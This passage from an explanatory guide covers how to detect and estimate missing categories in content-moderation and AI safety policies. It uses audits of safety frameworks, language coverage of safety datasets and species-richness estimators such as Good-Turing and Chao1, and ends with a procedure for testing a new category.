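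Their data also contain a case of a missing category. They sorted the developers' risks twice, once with the MIT categories and once with an older list from Google DeepMind that has no category for technical failures. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks under the MIT list. The corresponding category in the DeepMind list made up more than 62%, because it absorbed risks that had no category of their own. A team can look for the same effect by labelling one sample of posts under two lists. If "urging contact" is much larger under one of them, someone should read the extra posts.

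Material that falls outside a list doesn't always reveal a gap, because the list may not have been meant to cover it. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a list of security weaknesses in language model applications against a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, didn't fit. Many were serious, such as facial recognition systems that misidentified people, but they didn't involve language models. They were in the collection because the researchers had searched for AI incidents of every kind.

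### Auditing the definitions

Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help with homework about volcanoes. In passing, she mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, use this example to describe a gap that they found by reading definitions. They collected 174 categories from 17 safety frameworks, including Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and several benchmarks for children's safety, and sorted them by two questions:

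- Does the definition describe the model's output, the user's intent or the user's own situation?
- If it describes the user's situation, does the harm come from the user, the AI system or another person?

| What the definition describes | Source of the harm | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Not applicable | 104 |
| The user's intent | Not applicable | 25 |
| The user's situation | The AI system | 10 |
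| The user's situation | The user | 1 |
| The user's situation | The user's disclosure of personal information | 2 |
| The user's situation | Not specified | 2 |
| The user's situation | Another person | 0 |
| Too vague to classify | Unknown | 30 |

Child abuse appears in many of the frameworks, but only as something a model must not produce or a user must not request. No category covers a child who reports the abuse. A category's name can make this gap easy to miss. The KORA benchmark has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition concerns only what the chatbot must not say.

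Egal and Taskin's evidence that the category is missing is a little weaker than the proof they claim, because 30 definitions, including all 13 from WildGuard, were too vague to classify. Some of their coding is also debatable. For example, they count OpenAI's harassment category as a description of the model's output, but its definition refers to "content", which could equally mean a user's message. Reclassifying it would change the figure of 104 but would not fill the empty row.

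They also tested six chatbots with five invented disclosures in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open, gentle follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret, but none responded as well to the two disclosures in which children only hinted at their own distress or mentioned it during homework. The two researchers scored the replies separately, and all six of their disagreements concerned the case about the friend, so this contrast depends on how they resolved those disagreements. Because the test was small and had no comparison group, it also can't show that the missing category caused the poor replies.

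An audit of this kind needs no data, so it can find a gap before anyone has collected an example. It can only find gaps along the axes that the auditor chooses, however. The example harassment rule shows how much depends on that choice. One could sort its categories by how the harm reaches Dana:

- **Through the words themselves:** insult, threat, sexual degradation
- **Through something the post asks readers to do:** urging contact
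- **Through something the post makes it possible for readers to do:** no category

Her home address belongs in the last group. Sorting the same categories by how offensive their language is would not have revealed the gap, because an address isn't offensive.

### Categories that exist on paper but have no examples

A policy can name a harm that the training data doesn't cover in some languages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets across three languages, with some datasets covering more than one. For each language, they recorded whether the examples of each harm were native, meaning people originally wrote them in that language.

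| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partly covered | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

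Neither African language had native examples of self-harm or sexual content, subjects that people often discuss indirectly. A translated dataset is unlikely to contain a local euphemism for suicide, so a classifier trained on it could miss a post that uses one, even though the policy covers self-harm. The remedy is to collect native examples, because a new category would lack them too.

A less widely used language can be better covered in some respects. Swahili has native data on misinformation, from a project about an election, while the French data is all translated. Only one person assessed each language within a dataset, so a second assessor might change some entries.

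When a label matched none of their six harms, Onuoha and colleagues also recorded it as outside the framework instead of forcing it into the nearest category. This is how they noticed that a Swahili safety test was about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which none of the six covers. Someone who knew only that a national institute had tested safety in Swahili might have assumed that it had tested for hate speech or self-harm.

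### Estimating what remains unseen

None of these methods gives a team a way to know when to stop looking. Ecologists have the same problem when they use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species live in a forest. They look at the species they have seen only once or twice, because common species provide little information about what is missing. For a content policy, the posts correspond to the animals and the categories to the species.

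The simplest estimate comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, which his colleague I. J. Good later published. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give the Good-Turing estimate as

chance that the next item belongs to a new category ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of items in the sample and f₁ is the number of categories with exactly one item. If 30 of 2,000 coded posts are the sole members of their category, about 1.5% of further posts should fall into new categories.

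To see why, imagine the posts arrived in random order. The last one would have opened a new category only if no other post shared its category. That is true of 30 of the 2,000 posts, so the chance is 1.5%. The count of 30 would vary from sample to sample, so a reasonable range for the estimate is about 1% to 2%.

This gives the share of posts in unseen categories but not the number of those categories. For that, one can use an estimate called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

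number of unseen categories ≥ about f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of categories with exactly two items. If 12 categories have one item and six have two, the result is 144 ÷ 12 = 12, so at least about 12 more categories exist.

The formula follows from a model in which every category appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the number of categories seen once divided by the number never seen is λ, and the number seen twice divided by the number seen once is λ ÷ 2. In the example, 6 ÷ 12 is 0.5, so λ is 1 and the number never seen equals the number seen once, which is 12. Real categories differ in how common they are, and the rarest are the most likely to be absent from the sample, so the true number never seen is usually higher than this estimate. This is why *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity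 in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) describes Chao1 as a lower bound.

In the Policy Projector study, twelve experts defined 31 concepts, and three ideas came from more than one person. If exactly two people proposed each of those three, 25 ideas came up once and three came up twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next concept would be new is then 25 ÷ 31, or about 81%, and the Chao1 estimate is at least 100 further ideas. Neither figure is precise, because the concepts weren't a random sample of ideas and the researchers had asked for personal views, but the experts were clearly far from covering all the possible ideas.

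### When the estimates mislead

Both formulas assume that the items are a random sample of the content the team cares about. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the Good-Turing estimate in a proof about language models, states this condition formally by requiring each item to be an independent draw from the same distribution.

Content that a classifier has already flagged violates this assumption, because the classifier selects posts that resemble the existing categories. A post that gives Dana's address will probably never enter the queue. Suppose a team codes 2,000 flagged posts and finds only two that are alone in their category. The estimate of 0.1% means that the team has seen nearly every kind of post its classifier can catch, but it doesn't cover the kinds the classifier misses.

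A random sample avoids this problem but takes more work. In the Bluesky study, 2.7% of random posts were unsafe, so a team would need about 74,000 random posts to find 2,000 unsafe ones. Searching user reports that moderators rejected, or posts on which annotators disagree, would take less work and may reveal a new category sooner, but the formulas don't apply to those sources.

Duplicate labels cause the opposite error. The open labelling in *The AI Risk Observatory* produced 107 labels for 96 mentions, most of them near-duplicates. Until someone groups the synonyms, a list like this makes almost every category look rare. Biologists have the same problem when a DNA sequencing error adds a species that doesn't exist. Chiu and Chao note that with such errors, species seen only once can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. Chao1 is especially sensitive to these errors because it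 squares f₁. If half of the 12 categories seen once were misspelt versions of common ones, f₁ would be 6 and the estimate would fall from 12 unseen categories to 3.

The formulas above also assume that each item has one category. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, uses a version called Chao2 for items with several. Chao2 uses the number of categories that occur in exactly one item and the number that occur in exactly two, and the arithmetic is otherwise almost the same.

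Even with clean labels, the estimates can be too low. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple methods based on items seen once tend to underestimate when some categories are much rarer than others and the sample is small. The methods also assume that the content stays the same, so a sample from July 2025 could not have predicted the surge of companion grief in August. Most importantly, a category counts as seen only if an annotator notices it. If everyone marks Dana's address as harmless, it will join the largest category in the sample and lower the estimate.

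### New category, wider definition or no rule?

When content falls outside the list, adding a category is most useful if the platform needs to treat that content differently from everything already listed. For example, a platform that deletes home addresses immediately but gives users a day to remove a call for unwanted contact needs separate labels for the two. It also needs them if it has to report the two separately or explain its decisions to users.

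If the platform would treat both kinds of post the same way, a wider definition is simpler. "Urging contact" could become "urging or enabling unwanted contact", with Dana's home address as an example. This adds no new boundary between categories for annotators to argue about. But it makes the category less precise, and if the policy changes later, someone might have to separate the two kinds of post again.

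Some gaps in a policy don't need a new rule. "User frustration" was the largest category in the Reddit study, with 45% of posts, but many of those were routine complaints that a product team should handle. Grief over a lost AI companion is more serious, but it would make no sense to forbid people to write about it. Rowe and colleagues recommend that companies give notice before withdrawing a model and let users export their conversations.

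A child's disclosure of abuse is harder, because it needs a response and most moderation systems can only block or allow. Egal and Taskin point out that blocking the message would make matters worse, and that alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser. Children also often complain about their families. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations contain a real disclosure, and a classifier catches nine but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. With about 200 false alarms, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

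Egal and Taskin therefore want the category to be used first in testing, so that developers have to report how their chatbots respond. They don't propose a detector. A team can handle other missing categories the same way, by adding a label for research or evaluation before attaching any penalty to it.

### A procedure for finding and testing a category

No published study seems to have identified a missing category and then shown that adding it reduced errors. The following procedure combines the methods that have some support.

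1. **Sample unflagged content.** Draw posts at random from everything the current system allows. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of something that occurs once in 1,000 posts, the sample needs about 3,000.
2. **Label openly.** Ask annotators or a language model what each post does, to whom, and how it could hurt them. Don't ask whether it breaks the policy, because the answer for Dana's address would be no. If a model does the labelling, run it several times, since one run of Policy Projector found fewer than half of the hidden categories.
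3. **Group the descriptions.** Merge synonyms, check the groups against the original posts, and keep the rare ones.
4. **Decide what each group needs.** Someone with authority over the policy should choose between a new category, a wider definition and no rule.
5. **Test whether people can apply the change.** Give the new text to annotators who didn't help write it, along with posts that fit, posts that nearly fit and ordinary posts. For addresses, the near misses would include a shop that gives its own location.
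6. **Measure errors before and after.** Randomly assign new annotators to the old or new policy and compare the resulting actions on a fresh sample.

*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a way for researchers to judge, during or after data collection, whether more interviews would yield much new information. A moderation team could similarly stop the second step when a new batch produces no new groups. Even if 500 random posts contain nothing new, however, unseen categories could still account for up to about 0.6% of content, or 6,000 posts a day on a platform with a million daily posts.

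A team may also want to know how common a new category is. Policy Projector's language model can search for matching cases, but in a test of ten concepts, on average only 67% of the cases it found were correct. People should check a sample of the posts a model selects and a sample of those it leaves out.

The last step needs reference labels made independently of both versions of the policy. Leaving Dana's address up is correct under the old text but wrong under the new one, so each version would look better if the team scored it against its own definitions. The people responsible for the policy should decide what ought to happen to each post without knowing which version led to which label.

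Suppose the fresh sample contains 20 posts that reveal a private address and 60 that give a business address. The table shows a possible result.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private addresses removed | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Business addresses removed by mistake | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |

The new category catches 12 more violations and causes six more wrongful removals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the platform weighs leaving up a home address against deleting a shop notice. Before deciding, the team could add a sentence to the policy that allows businesses to post their own addresses, then repeat the comparison on new posts.
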